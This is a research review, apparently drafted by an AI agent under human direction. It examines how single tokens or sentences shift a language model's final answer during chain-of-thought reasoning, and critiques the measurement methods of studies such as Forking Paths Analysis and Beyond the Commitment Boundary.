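The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and two small models, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. The curves may be less smooth in much longer traces or for open-ended answers. Silico, an autonomous AI agent, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes Silico as an agent that plans and runs experiments. The team has published its code, so others can check the analysis.

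### Gradual changes that look like jumps

Gradual changes can also produce false jumps, because a model made of flat segments has to represent a slope as one or more jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated probabilities that rose steadily over five steps of reasoning, their procedure attributed the change to a single step in 81% of cases, and in 67% when the rise took ten steps. When they track the probability of the trace's own answer, they estimate that extended slopes occur in 4–13% of real traces, most often in those of the model that reasons at length. A model made of sloped segments, as in Forking Paths Analysis, can represent such a rise without a jump.

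Forced answers can mislead in a similar way. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measure the entropy of a forced answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. To show a typical trace, they line up 100 traces at the point where each one's entropy falls most sharply, then average them. The average drops abruptly at that point, but lining up the traces this way would produce an abrupt drop even if each one declined gradually with random ups and downs. The lasting difference between the entropy levels before and after the drop is better evidence of a change, though it doesn't show how quickly the change happened.

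Xu and colleagues also use a method called CUSUM to detect the change while the model is still writing. After each step i, it updates a score:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + ln( f₁(H_i) / f₀(H_i) ))

H_i is the entropy at that step, f₁ is its distribution when the model is confident, and f₀ is its distribution when the model is uncertain. The score rises when entropy is low and falls when it is high, but never below zero. The method reports a change once the score reaches a threshold h. Under the standard assumptions, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h steps, so a threshold of 6.9 gives an average of at least about 1,000 steps. Those assumptions include independent measurements within each phase, but neighbouring steps share most of their text. CUSUM also assumes that there are two phases, so an alarm can't show that the change between them was sudden.

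### What a study should report

Readers need to know how many continuations were sampled at each position and how far apart the measured positions were, because these determine which jumps the study could detect. A study that measures every sixteenth token cannot rule out a jump that occurs and reverses between two measurements. A claim that a jump occurs at a single token should also include the range of positions that fit the data almost as well.

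The study should also report how large a change had to be to count as a jump, and how often the whole procedure finds one in flat series of the same length. Results can also depend on the software. *Forking Fast* reports that a widely available implementation of PELT could replace a user's cost function with its default without warning, which greatly changed the number of segments found at a given penalty.

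The most direct check is to measure the jump again with new continuations. Scanning 300 positions with 30 continuations each takes 9,000 in total. Sampling another 1,000 on each side of the most promising jump would add only 2,000, and would measure the jump's size with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. The study should report the size from these new continuations, since the first estimate is likely to be too high.

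## How much can one token or sentence change the final answer?

A single token can make a model almost always fail a question that it might well have answered correctly. But in the experiments below, the share of texts without a clear jump ranges from almost none to all, depending on the task, the model and the definition of a jump. These experiments all let the model continue freely from each prefix, so the probabilities are resampled answer probabilities.

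### Three forks in texts by GPT-3.5

Some of the clearest examples come from Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues applied to GPT-3.5 in December 2024. One example uses a question about an actress from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, started with a probability of about 40%, and the distribution of final answers barely changed until token position 34. There the model wrote "Mia", and almost all of the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, exactly five years before Tunney. When the researchers put "Robin" at that position instead, the continuations led to completely different answers.

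The next reasoning step placed Mia Sara in a film she did not appear in. This second error made little difference because the answer was already settled. Ordinary confidence checks on the finished text do not reveal how the answer became settled. Measuring the final answer's probability directly and asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage both gave nearly 100% for Mia Sara.

On a physics question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. In the next sentence it stated the result as 9.8 m/s², the familiar value for gravity at the Earth's surface. The answer probabilities had been stable for most of the text, but at that number they suddenly concentrated on the wrong option.

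In a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of simple mathematics exercises, a less obvious token choice changed the most likely final answer. After the words "weekly consumption", the model could open a parenthesis or write "by". The most likely answer was $3,528 with the parenthesis and $504 with "by". The first number is seven times the second, so the parenthesis may have affected whether the model multiplied by the number of days in a week. Both answers are wrong; the correct one, 21, was the most likely at the beginning but disappeared partway through the text.

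### How often the GPT-3.5 texts contain a jump

Bigelow and colleagues counted the texts in which their change-point model found at least one change with 90% confidence:

| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Keep track of whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve word problems | 27% |
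| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

Averaged over the seven tasks, 71% of the texts have no change point. In most of these, the model favours one answer throughout. CoinFlip is so easy for GPT-3.5 that a token has hardly any uncertainty to remove. The shares are imprecise because each task has about 30 texts, and even zero out of 30 is compatible with a true share of nearly 10%.

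The high figure for LastLetter is less dramatic than it seems because, in many of those texts, the outcome distribution stays uncertain until the model writes the answer, then collapses. AQuA and MMLU also have many change points near the end. A jump is almost unavoidable if the answer is still uncertain when the model states it. Most change points in HotpotQA and GSM8K fall in the middle of the text, where they may correspond to individual reasoning steps. Some of the sharp changes in AQuA take place over a few tokens, so even a clear fork isn't always caused by a single token.

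### Tokens that the model could have written

The change-point model detects only the effects of tokens in the base path. At many positions, the language model might have written another token that would have led to a different outcome. To measure this risk, Bigelow and colleagues used survival analysis, a set of methods for estimating the time until a particular event. Here the event is the choice of a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution.

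The hazard h(t) is the probability of such a choice at position t. To calculate it, the program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens whose outcome distribution is more than 0.6 away from that of the token in the base path, using the same measure of distance as the change-point analysis. A text survives to its end, position T, if it avoids the event at every position:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

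Small hazards accumulate. If 30 positions each have a hazard of 5%, the text survives with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

This is the standard formula. The formula in the December 2024 preprint is S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t), which is probably a mistake in the write-up. The product of many hazards is close to zero, so by that formula survival would rise towards 100% as a text got longer. But the survival curves in the preprint fall, and average survival at the end of a text ranges from 13% for MMLU to 33% for AQuA.

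Taken at face value, these figures mean that most texts had a more than 50% chance of turning into something quite different. But CoinFlip's survival rate of 20% is hard to reconcile with its level curves. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 means that each answer's probability has changed by 42 percentage points. If 80% of runs included a token that lowered the usual answer's probability to 58% or less, that probability could be at most about 66% at the start (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 58%). Yet in most CoinFlip texts, one answer has a probability close to 100% from the first token. Sampling noise may explain the discrepancy, because the distribution for each token is estimated from 30 continuations, a few of which can have most of the weight, and the fixed threshold does not account for sampling error. The true survival rates may therefore be higher.

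A token can have a large influence and still produce no visible jump. Suppose the model writes a token that had a probability of π, and that this token makes an answer more likely by D than the alternatives would on average. The answer's probability then shifts by:

shift = (1 − π) × D

Du and colleagues prove this relation for whole steps of reasoning, and it also holds for tokens. If D is 80 percentage points and the token had a probability of 95%, the shift is only four points, because the answer's earlier probability already mostly reflected that token. In the physics answer, "9" had a probability of 54%, so writing it could change any answer's probability by at most 46 points.

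This makes one of the results for GPT-3.5 puzzling. Bigelow and colleagues checked whether forking tokens are just unlikely tokens. They found almost no correlation between a token's probability and whether it was a forking token, and many of the clearest change points fell on high-probability tokens. But a token with a probability of 95% can't shift an answer's probability by more than five percentage points. The change-point model may have placed some jumps one token late. The outcome distribution at a position averages over the tokens that could come next, so the effect of the chosen token appears only at the following position. For example, a jump caused by "Mia" could be attributed to "Sara", which is presumably a very likely token after "Mia".

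*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies both ways of thinking about influence to sentences. Its first measure, resampling importance, compares the answers that the model reaches from just before a sentence with those it reaches from just after. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions p and q:

KL(p, q) = Σ_k p_k ln( p_k / q_k )

The second measure, counterfactual importance, is closer to D. It compares continuations after the original sentence with continuations in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning.

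Du and colleagues object to both measures. The divergence shows that the answer probabilities changed, but not whether the sentence made a particular answer more or less likely. For example, it is 0.83 when the probabilities of two answers go from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, and also 0.83 when they go back. It can also be large because probability moved between two answers that are not of interest. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few continuations contain a different one. Du and colleagues therefore measure the change in the probability of one chosen answer.

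### Insights, tangents and lucky guesses in mathematics

Bachmann and colleagues looked for large shifts in the potential, which is the probability that the model ends on the correct answer. Their main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult 30-question competition. They generated 128 responses per question, kept the correct ones, and left out questions that a model always answered correctly from the start.

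In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the smallest sphere that would hold certain boxes. It began well by expressing the radius in terms of a box's sides. It then tried a general inequality that gives too low a bound for this problem, and the potential dropped sharply. Bachmann and colleagues call such a detour a tangent. The potential recovered when the model identified that two sides must be equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. They call these rises insights, because a person would also find the steps difficult.

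The last rise in the same trace came at a simple arithmetic step that the model often got wrong, although it had just done harder arithmetic reliably. This is a reasoning jump, a sharp rise at a step that looks easy. Another trace has a jump at the word "corresponding". Without this word, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and get wrong values. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word makes the model write down the values it has already worked out. In a third trace, the potential rose only slightly when the model derived two equations and solved for the first unknown, but rose much more when it put that value into an equation to get the second.

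To count these patterns, they divided each trace into 20 chunks (their cost estimate gives 15) and applied four definitions:

- An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points from one chunk to the next, excluding the last two steps.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, which may be spread over several chunks.
- A late spike occurs when the potential is still below 5% at the second-to-last measurement, although the final answer is correct.
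- A curve is monotonic if it never falls by more than 10 points from one chunk to the next.

The table shows the share of correct AIME traces that meet each definition. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models:

| Model | Insight | Late spike | Tangent | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
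| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

Between 38% and 64% of the traces have no insight. Some of these have a late spike, which is also a jump, but at least 24% of the traces by Qwen2.5-7B and 64% of those by Qwen3-32B have neither. Large jumps are rarer on easier problems. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 70–81% of the traces have no insight, and late spikes are also rare. The share without an insight is 59–70% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 71–83% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

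The count of insights includes the unexplained jumps, because an insight is defined only by the size of the rise. The count is also weak evidence about the effect of single sentences, because one chunk of a 10,000-token trace contains 500 tokens, and the potential could rise gradually by 40 points within it.

Sampling noise hardly affects the counts of insights and tangents, because with 128 continuations the difference between two neighbouring values has a standard error of at most about six points. It has a much larger effect on the share of monotonic curves in the last column. If the true potential stayed at 50% throughout, about two out of three traces would still show a fall of more than 10 points somewhere by chance. The potential is therefore less erratic than the low shares suggest.

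Late spikes usually indicate guessing. In one trace by Qwen3-0.6B, the potential stays flat through almost the whole text, and the model then outputs the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that its reasoning doesn't support it. AIME answers are whole numbers, which makes a lucky guess easier. Such guesses inflate pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Bachmann and colleagues show that pass@k for the two Qwen2.5 models drops considerably when they remove responses with a late spike. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, they raised the threshold for a late spike to 25%, and 18–19% of the traces by the two models tested had such a spike.

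The potential does not have to fall during a trace. Bachmann and colleagues built traces chunk by chunk, sampling several candidates at each step and keeping the one with the highest potential. The potential rises almost steadily along these traces. The method takes far too much compute for ordinary use, and with unlimited candidates it would simply find a lucky guess.

### Giving part of a trace to a weaker model

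If an insight contains useful information, it should help other models too. Bachmann and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-0.6B finish traces begun by two stronger models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, the latter from a different developer. The weaker model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose quickly with both, though more with traces from its own model family. The first 20% of a trace was enough to clearly improve accuracy, including on questions the weaker model had not solved before.

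In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B again improved clearly after seeing 20% of a solution by the much larger Qwen3-235B. The larger model wrote these solutions as clean summaries after it had finished reasoning, so their opening sentences may already reflect the right approach, which the beginning of an ordinary trace might not.

The weaker models' average accuracy rose as they received more of the trace, so part of the benefit comes from the text itself and does not depend on the model that wrote it. But the average could rise this way whether individual problems became solvable suddenly or gradually, so the gains don't show that a single sentence provides the benefit.

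### Sudden and gradual climbs

Du and colleagues measured the probability after every step, which locates shifts more precisely than dividing a trace into 20 chunks. They used 30 problems from each of six mathematics tests, with 10 responses per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They turned off thinking mode, in which the models produce a long reasoning trace before answering. They also tested the smallest model with it on, using three of the six tests and leaving out the longest responses.

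They call the probability of an answer high at a given step if at least 32 of the 50 continuations end in it, which makes it very likely that the true probability is above 50%. Each response then falls into one of six patterns:

| Pattern | Probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| High throughout | High at every step |
| Sudden climb | Not high at first but high at the end, with one step adding at least half of the climb |
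| Gradual climb | Not high at first but high at the end, with no single step adding half of the climb |
| Dip and recovery | High at first and at the end, but not at some point in between |
| High, then lost | High at some point, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high at any step |

The climb is the difference between the lowest and highest values in the response. A gradual climb can still contain large jumps. For example, a probability that rises from 5% to 95% in three equal jumps of 30 percentage points counts as gradual.

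Du and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer in responses that got it wrong. With thinking mode off, this probability rose suddenly in 48–56% of the responses and gradually in 39–46%. With thinking mode on, it rose suddenly in 24% and gradually in 59%. The wrong answer was already likely at the first step in 1–3% of responses without thinking and 12.4% with it. Thinking traces are longer, which gives noise more chances to create a large apparent step, so noise is unlikely to explain their lower share of sudden rises.

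Across all responses, the models differed most in the probability of the correct answer at the beginning. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of responses in the "high throughout" pattern from 24% to 61%, and the larger models without thinking reached 39%. Almost all of the increase came from the "never high" pattern. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and larger size help because the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins. This conclusion goes further than the measurements support, because a model with a high resampled probability may still need its reasoning.

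The stricter procedure described earlier, which requires a lasting change of more than 10 points at a single identifiable step, finds few such steps. In the smallest model's responses, they make up about 2% of all steps without thinking and about 0.5% with thinking. The median change at these steps is 31 points across the models. Without thinking, nearly every response to the difficult AIME problems contains at least one such step, while more responses on easier tests have none. The smallest model's thinking traces contain 617 such steps across 731 responses, so at least 15% of the responses have none.

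A hint in the prompt can remove most of the jumps. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the online community had clearly judged to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 42% of the responses contained no consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share rose to 85%, and the model judged the writer not in the wrong on 95 of the 100 posts, up from 37 without the hint. With the hint, the answer was usually settled before the reasoning started. A response without a consequential step may still contain a slow drift, or a jump that the procedure could not assign to one step.

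### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

In a trace for a geometry problem, the model twice raised the possibility that it had made a mistake, in steps that look almost identical. The first, about the problem's setup, left the probability of its eventual answer unchanged. The second, about the coordinates of a point, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could identify such steps from the text alone. Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and estimated how much that step had changed the probability of the response's final answer. The researchers compared the judges' rankings with the steps that resampling had identified as consequential.

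Du and colleagues scored each ranking by its PR-AUC, which is 1 if all the consequential steps come first. A random ranking scores about 0.02, because about 2% of the steps are consequential. Even a ranking based on the true probabilities would not score 1, because the measured labels contain sampling noise. To estimate a realistic maximum, they used half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065 on responses to problems from five of the tests and 0.080 on those from the sixth.

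On new responses from the five tests, models trained specifically for this task scored 0.28–0.30 when the answer was wrong, but only 0.065–0.10 when it was correct. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, compared with 8–16% in those with correct answers.

Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easier to recognise than the steps that lead a model to a correct answer. The untrained judges improved with size, so judges much larger than these might do better. Among the trained models, size made little difference, which suggests that the text contains only limited information about which steps changed the answer.

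## When does a reasoning model settle on its answer, and do later doubts reopen it?

A reasoning model often works out an answer, writes "wait" and then checks its work, sometimes for hundreds of tokens. To find out whether the checking changes the answer, researchers force the model to answer at different points in its reasoning. In many of the traces they have examined, the model can give its final answer well before the reasoning ends, and the rest of the text seldom changes it. But the clearest results come from traces selected because reasoning helped, and later text may still be able to change an answer even if it seldom does.

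### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* stopped three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B, after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. The questions came from MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. After each sentence i, the researchers recorded the answer and a confidence score, p_i, which is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. They compared this score with a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning, p_0, and the confidence after the whole trace, p_n:

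τ = p_0 + ½ (p_n − p_0)

If a model's confidence is 30% without reasoning and 90% after the whole trace, the threshold is 60%. Each sentence then falls into one of three stages:

- **No guess:** the confidence is no higher than the threshold.
- **Intermediate guess:** the confidence is above the threshold, but the answer differs from the one after the whole trace.
- **Final guess:** the confidence is above the threshold, and the answer matches the one after the whole trace.

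On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's confidence is usually close to either its level without reasoning or its level after the whole trace. In the median trace, the largest rise at a single sentence is 4.6 times the second largest (3,119 traces, 95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). A steady climb would give a ratio near one, so this is good evidence that the model's forced answers often change at one sentence. Both results are for gpt-oss-20b only.

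The position of the commitment boundary, the sentence with the largest rise, depends more on the model than on the benchmark. Gpt-oss-20b reaches it after 43–68% of its reasoning tokens and gemma-4-26B-A4B after 13–23%. These percentages also depend on how much the model writes after the boundary. A boundary at token 400 is 80% of the way through a 500-token trace but 20% of the way through a 2,000-token trace. Gemma may therefore have low percentages because it finds its answers quickly or because it keeps writing for a long time afterwards.

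Many traces pass through other answers first. On MATH-500, 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces contain at least one intermediate guess before the boundary, and the share rises to 89% if guesses below the confidence threshold count too. Traces with intermediate guesses average 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Separate traces for the same problem also tend to contain the same guesses. In a typical pair, 71% of the distinct guesses occur in both traces.

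The researchers interpret each intermediate guess as a hypothesis that the model considers and later revises, but some may be partial results. In the earlier multiplication example, a model that has just written "40 × 48 = 1,920" might give 1,920 if it had to answer immediately, even though it was about to subtract 144. Partial results would also recur across traces of the same problem.

### Which traces the study includes

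The researchers dropped traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, as well as traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. These rules make sense for studying how reasoning helps, but they guarantee a large rise in every remaining trace. The ratio of 4.6 comes from 3,119 traces, whereas 16 traces for each of the 500 problems would give 8,000. The study therefore shows how abruptly confidence rises when it rises a lot, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

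Taken literally, the second rule also removes nearly all the traces that end in a wrong answer, because it requires the correct answer to finish with a probability of at least 50%. A later test on MATH-500 can't have used this rule, since its full traces were right only 80% of the time. Even without that rule, the first rule excludes cases in which a model starts with the right answer and reasons its way to a wrong one, and those cases matter for whether doubts can reopen an answer.

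A third rule removes traces in which an intermediate answer differs from the final one but begins with the same token. For example, if the model writes numbers digit by digit, an intermediate guess of 420 would exclude a trace whose final answer is 49. Traces with many intermediate answers are more likely to be removed, so the rule favours traces with one clean jump. It removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of gemma's AIME traces, leaving only about 39 of 90.

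Another problem is that the confidence score measures confidence in whichever answer is leading. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 30% to 85% when it reaches the wrong answer, 24, drops to 60% during a check, and rises to 90% when it switches to the right answer, 36. The largest rise is at the wrong answer, so the boundary would come before the switch to the right one. The researchers also report that confidence stays above the threshold after the boundary in all their traces, but with this score, that doesn't show that the answer stays the same.

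The paper's appendix instead defines the score as the probability of the final answer's first token. This definition would avoid the problem, but it does not fit the three stages, because in an intermediate guess that token's probability would have to exceed the threshold while another token was more likely. That is possible only if the threshold is below 50%. The problem may be small for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, its intermediate guesses almost disappear after the boundary, and in the AIME traces that the researchers kept for a further test, the answer at the boundary always matched the final one.

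Even a correctly placed boundary may mark where the model finishes a calculation rather than where it chooses between answers, as in the multiplication example. The study's rules select questions like this one because the model cannot answer them without reasoning. The study used only forced answers, but resampling at the same sentences would show whether the final answer was ever in doubt.

### Can the text after the boundary still change the answer?

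If gpt-oss-20b stops at the boundary, it can already give its final answer, so it does not need the rest of the trace to produce it. To test whether the rest has any effect, the researchers altered some of the numbers in the AIME traces by adding or subtracting up to five. In one condition they altered numbers after the boundary and kept the whole trace. In the other they altered numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer:

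| Share of numbers altered | Earlier part altered | Later part altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* concludes that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the last figure in the table, because 28% of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. Both can be true only if "no influence" means that deleting the later text makes no difference, since a model can give the same answer without a passage and still change its answer when the passage contains an error.

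The two conditions also leave the model with different amounts of correct text. It still has the whole correct earlier part when the later part contains errors, but when the earlier part contains errors, the later part is missing and the model has no other text to rely on. The difference between 61% and 95% therefore reflects both where the errors are and how much correct text remains. A fairer test would keep the later part in place when altering the earlier part, and would alter the same number of tokens in both conditions.

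Some of the altered numbers may be the answer itself. The model could then change its answer by copying the wrong number, without following the reasoning around it. This could inflate the effect in either condition, since the sentence at the boundary may state the answer and later sentences may repeat it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives another reason for caution. It studies three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems with two to six digits, where the model often writes out the carries. The researchers blocked the model's attention to particular lines of its reasoning, let it continue, and checked whether the relevant digit of the answer changed.

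Blocking the line that used a carry had little more effect than blocking a random line. But the line before it often contained the same information, because the model had calculated the carry there. When the researchers blocked both lines, the fully trained model's digit changed significantly more often than when they blocked a random pair. They tentatively suggest that the model recovered the carry from the earlier line when it could not use the later one. If so, testing one passage at a time can make a passage seem unimportant even though the model depends on the information in it.

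In this experiment, blocking both lines also changed other digits and sometimes affected whether the model finished, so the effect cannot be due to the missing carry alone. The traces are step-by-step answers from a model trained to be brief, so they may not behave like the long traces of reasoning models.

The arithmetic study distinguishes between being able to give the correct answer and keeping it. A forced answer at the boundary measures only whether the model can give it. Repeating an intermediate result later might not improve that ability but could still help the model keep the answer if it makes a mistake further on. Repetition could also do harm, because a model can preserve a mistake in the same way as a correct result. The study proposes testing whether shortened traces still work when some intermediate information is wrong or missing.

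### How often answers change in other studies

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changes its forced answer on only 32% of queries and writes another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages combine tasks with very different results. The table separates them and adds three harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. A lasting change is one that remains after the researchers remove short flips. The first four rows are for Qwen3-4B:

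| Task | Traces with any change | Changes per trace | Lasting changes per trace | Tokens after the last lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Multiple choice | 41% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Search queries | 47% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Numerical answers | 81% | 7.2 | 1.6 | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 61% | 10.8 | 1.3 | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 10.9 | 1.5 | 60% |
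| AIME 2026 | 73% | 14.3 | 2.1 | 33% |

The model almost never reconsiders which tool to use, but its forced answer to a numerical question usually changes at least once. Most of these changes are brief. On the AIME problems, each trace has about 14 changes, of which about two last. A brief change may not involve reconsideration, since the two answers may be almost equally likely.

The last column needs a baseline, because even randomly placed changes leave some text after the last one. One change at a random position leaves half of the trace after it on average, and two changes leave a third. The column evidently leaves out traces without any change, since nearly all the tool-choice traces would otherwise count as 100%. The remaining traces with numerical answers have about two lasting changes each, and 52% of their tokens come after the last one. These answers seem to settle earlier than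 chance would predict, but the difference is only about 19 percentage points. This comparison is rough, because the number of changes varies between traces.

Ballon and colleagues found a more gradual pattern with three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models. The average probability of the eventual answer rose during the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% after the full trace, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. Because these are averages, each trace could still contain a single jump at a different point.

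The models kept changing their answers on difficult questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the share of answers that changed from one tenth of the trace to the next generally fell as the reasoning progressed. On GPQA Diamond, it stayed about the same for most of the trace. The models also went from a right answer at the beginning to a wrong one at the end on 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Some of the early right answers were presumably lucky guesses, particularly on GPQA Diamond, which has only four options. The commitment-boundary study excludes traces that go from right to wrong, so its results cannot show how often continued reasoning overturns a correct answer.

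Longer text alone does not explain the rise in accuracy. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the reasoning with random tokens of the same length, accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +4.2 percentage points relative to no reasoning. Reasoning about a different question changed it by between −18.4 and +3.0 points. The model's own reasoning added 18.1–33.1 points in its original order and 0.3–10.8 points in random order. The models therefore depend mainly on the question-specific content of the trace, even if a given sentence near the end makes no difference.

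### Are wrong answers less settled?

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, tested seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. They split each reasoning trace at expressions such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". From each of these points, they let the model continue freely once, instead of making it answer immediately, and compared the answers it reached.

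The continuations often soon agreed on the correct answer when the original trace was right, but tended to reach many different answers when it was wrong. Even then, the correct answer was sometimes the most common one. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 points on the 2025 problems. With 30 problems per year, these gains amount to four and three more correct answers.

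Part of this gain may come from the method's larger token allowance. The researchers limited each run to 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation from late in a trace could make the total text much longer than the original response. Some original traces may have reached the limit before finishing. The paper also states that the most common answer was never wrong when the original one was right, but this cannot be right if choosing the most common answer lowered accuracy for two model and dataset combinations, as the paper reports.

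Hammoud and colleagues used greedy decoding for the original trace and, in one of the two versions of the experiment, for the continuations too. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so each continuation in that version should reproduce the rest of the trace and the same answer. Some answers differed, which must be due to something else, such as the token limit, a change in how the program formatted or tokenised the text, or small rounding differences in the computation. The main evidence that wrong answers fluctuate more comes from this version. It may show that wrong traces are easier to disturb, but it doesn't measure how the model's answer probabilities changed during the reasoning.

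Wrong answers can also be very stable. In the tests by Datta and colleagues on Humanity's Last Exam, 39% of traces had the same forced answer from start to finish, but only 5% of final answers were correct. So in at least 34% of traces, the model would have given the same wrong answer before it started reasoning and after every sentence of its reasoning.

But an unchanging forced answer does not prove the outcome was fixed, because a model that reasons freely can move away from its first guess. Du and colleagues resampled mathematics responses and found that a wrong final answer was rarely likely at the first step, although they used different questions.

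Confidence doesn't reliably separate stable right answers from stable wrong ones. Ballon and colleagues found that the probability of the leading answer rose during reasoning whether that answer was right or wrong. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. A model can therefore grow much more confident as it reasons without its confidence becoming a better sign of correctness.

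A long wrong trace can also influence another model. When Ballon and colleagues had a second model continue from the first 20% of a wrong trace, it repeated the wrong answer on 15–33% of GPQA Diamond questions. With 80% of the trace, it repeated the answer on 30–57%, and its share of correct answers fell from 43–68% to 26–50%. Additional wrong reasoning seems to make recovery harder, but the two groups of questions differ. Each group includes only questions that the first model still got wrong at that point, and those it got wrong after 80% of its reasoning are probably harder on average.

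### Does "wait" mark a real change?

Words such as "wait" are a poor indication of whether the forced answer is still changing. On three of its four benchmarks, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* counted sentences with "wait", "but", "check" or similar expressions among their first three words. These expressions were about as common before the boundary, where the answer becomes stable, as after it, and none became consistently more or less common across all three models.

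d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined whether a visible change of method leads to better answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a particular car. They tested the smallest model at 20 points during training and at four temperatures, with eight responses per question each time. This produced 723,200 traces, and the larger models added another 320,000.

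A program first searched the traces for expressions such as "wait" and "actually". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the reasoning had changed direction. Its judgements on MATH-500 agreed well with those of human readers (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). The method cannot detect a change that the reasoning model doesn't put into words. The prompts also encouraged the models to reconsider their work, so the changes weren't entirely spontaneous.

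Across all models, 6.3% of traces contained such a shift. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a shift and 16.4% in those without. But about 83% of its shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. The overall gap is therefore largely a result of combining tasks of unequal difficulty. The results for each task are more informative:

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
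|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, traces with a shift were much less accurate for all three models. In the crosswords they were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant among responses to the same clue. There was no sign that shifts became more useful as training progressed.

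Some of the gap in mathematics arises because models change direction more often on difficult problems. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the smallest model's gap from 18 percentage points to about eight. Even this comparison doesn't show that changing direction lowers accuracy, because a model may be more likely to do so when its reasoning has already gone wrong, and might have done even worse if it had carried on. A direct test would measure the probability of the correct answer immediately before and after the change. Du and colleagues did something similar for the geometry problem described earlier, where two almost identical expressions of doubt had very different effects.

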